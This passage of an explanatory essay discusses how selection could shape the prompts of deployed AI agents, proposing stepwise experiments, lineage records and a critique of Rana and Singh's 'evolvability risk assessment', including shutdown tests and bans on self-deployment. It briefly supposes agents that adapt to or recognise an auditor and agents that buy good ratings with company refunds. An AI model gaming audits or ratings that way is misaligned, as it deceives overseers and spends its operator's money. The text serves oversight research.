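A cleaner method is to keep one model and add abilities to it. Pilgrim and colleagues switched off extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering, and gave the agents no memory, feedback or information about payment. An experimenter could add these one at a time. Memory and feedback would allow learning, and knowledge of the payment rule would allow planning. A description of how the auditor picks cases would let an agent adapt to the auditor. Telling the rewriting model what the market rewards would make variation more directed. Each addition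 corresponds to one difference between simple and advanced agents, so if a prediction failed, the most recent addition would help the experimenter identify the cause. Pilgrim's 30 runs required 15,000 answers from agents, and five steps of the same size would require 75,000.

A series of successes would be encouraging but limited evidence. If the predictions held at four steps out of four, the chance of failure at a similar step could still be as high as 53 percent, by the same calculation that gives the bound for unseen outcomes. The next step may also differ from the earlier ones. For example, the first model to recognise audits could break a pattern that held for every weaker model.

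Several experiments have parts of this design. The donor game experiment compared three models under the same rules but had no neutral control. Ying and colleagues compared six models but did not put a population under selection. The 512-user study mixed its three models in one population, where they competed with one another. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral control but used only one model, and they describe testing other models as the natural next experiment.

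### Counting copies in real companies

Even if every prediction about agents in an experiment were correct, researchers would need to know how companies copy and drop prompts before applying the results to deployed agents. Pilgrim and colleagues say their rule captures broadly how people try out prompts, abandon those that do badly and copy those that do well. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of companies doing it, and Rana and Singh's letter contains no data either. We therefore can't learn from either paper how strong selection on deployed agents is, or which traits it favours.

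A useful field record would list every prompt a company uses, the prompt it came from, what changed, who or what chose it, and when the company dropped it. An independent reviewer would also have to check how a sample of the agents behaved. The Price equation could then separate selection from other causes of change, such as staff or a language model rewriting the prompts.

Real records would be messier. Some prompts have no parent because an employee wrote them from scratch, and the usual form of the Price equation doesn't account for them. Others combine lines from several prompts, or come from a colleague's message that nobody saved. A company may also drop a good prompt because a project ended, which adds to drift. The share of copying decisions that depend on an agent's results may be the most important number to collect. If it is 5 percent, selection is much weaker than in the arithmetic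 market.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh propose something close to such a record, an "evolvability risk assessment" that they want added to existing AI risk management. Assessors would use it to check whether a deployed system contains all the parts of an evolutionary loop. It covers five properties, which can also be used to compare a simulation with a deployment. The last column of the table describes an invented company.

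| Property | Arithmetic market | A customer-service deployment |
|---|---|---|
| How new agents arise | A script replaces removed agents | A script replaces all agents weekly |
| What persists from one agent to the next | The prompt | The prompt, memory and tools |
| Where variation comes from | One language model rewrites prompts | Staff and a language model edit prompts |
| What drives selection | Profit under a fixed rule | Cases marked as solved |
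| What agents can reach | A tool for submitting answers | Email, refunds and customer records |

A forecast from the arithmetic market would be weakest for behaviours that its agents had no way to develop. They pass on no memory, so the market provides no evidence about habits that spread through memory. They also can't issue refunds, so selection could not favour agents that buy good ratings with the company's money.

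Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and several other components. This is the most useful part of the proposal for research, because the records would supply most of the missing field data. Rana and Singh would also allow release only if the agent cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, every variant carries a signature that the developer can revoke, and the system passes shutdown tests set in advance. These conditions would help to keep a deployment in the breeder scenario.

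The letter describes the conditions as thresholds but gives no numbers for them. A rule against self-deployment is easy to state as a yes or no, but heritable persistence and selection are matters of degree. A company that copies one prompt a year has all the parts of an evolutionary loop, as does a dog breeder, but neither faces much immediate risk from it. A measurable version would need quantities such as the number of generations per month, how closely new agents resemble their parents in behaviour, and how strongly copying depends on results.

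A regulator could not take cut-off values directly from a simulation. The average critical mutation rate in Avida rose by almost half when Comas and colleagues changed how programs got their first turn at the processor. A limit on how often agents may rewrite their prompts would probably be at least as sensitive to seemingly minor details. Regulators could use simulations to choose which quantities to monitor, but they would have to set the limits using data from deployed systems.

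Two deployments can also match on all five properties and still evolve differently. The donor game would get the same assessment with Claude or GPT-4o as the player, yet generosity rose with one model and fell with the other. The assessment leaves out what the agents tend to do before any selection and how well they can plan, learn or recognise an audit. A developer could add these by running each new model through a standard market with a neutral control before release, then comparing the result with later lineage records.
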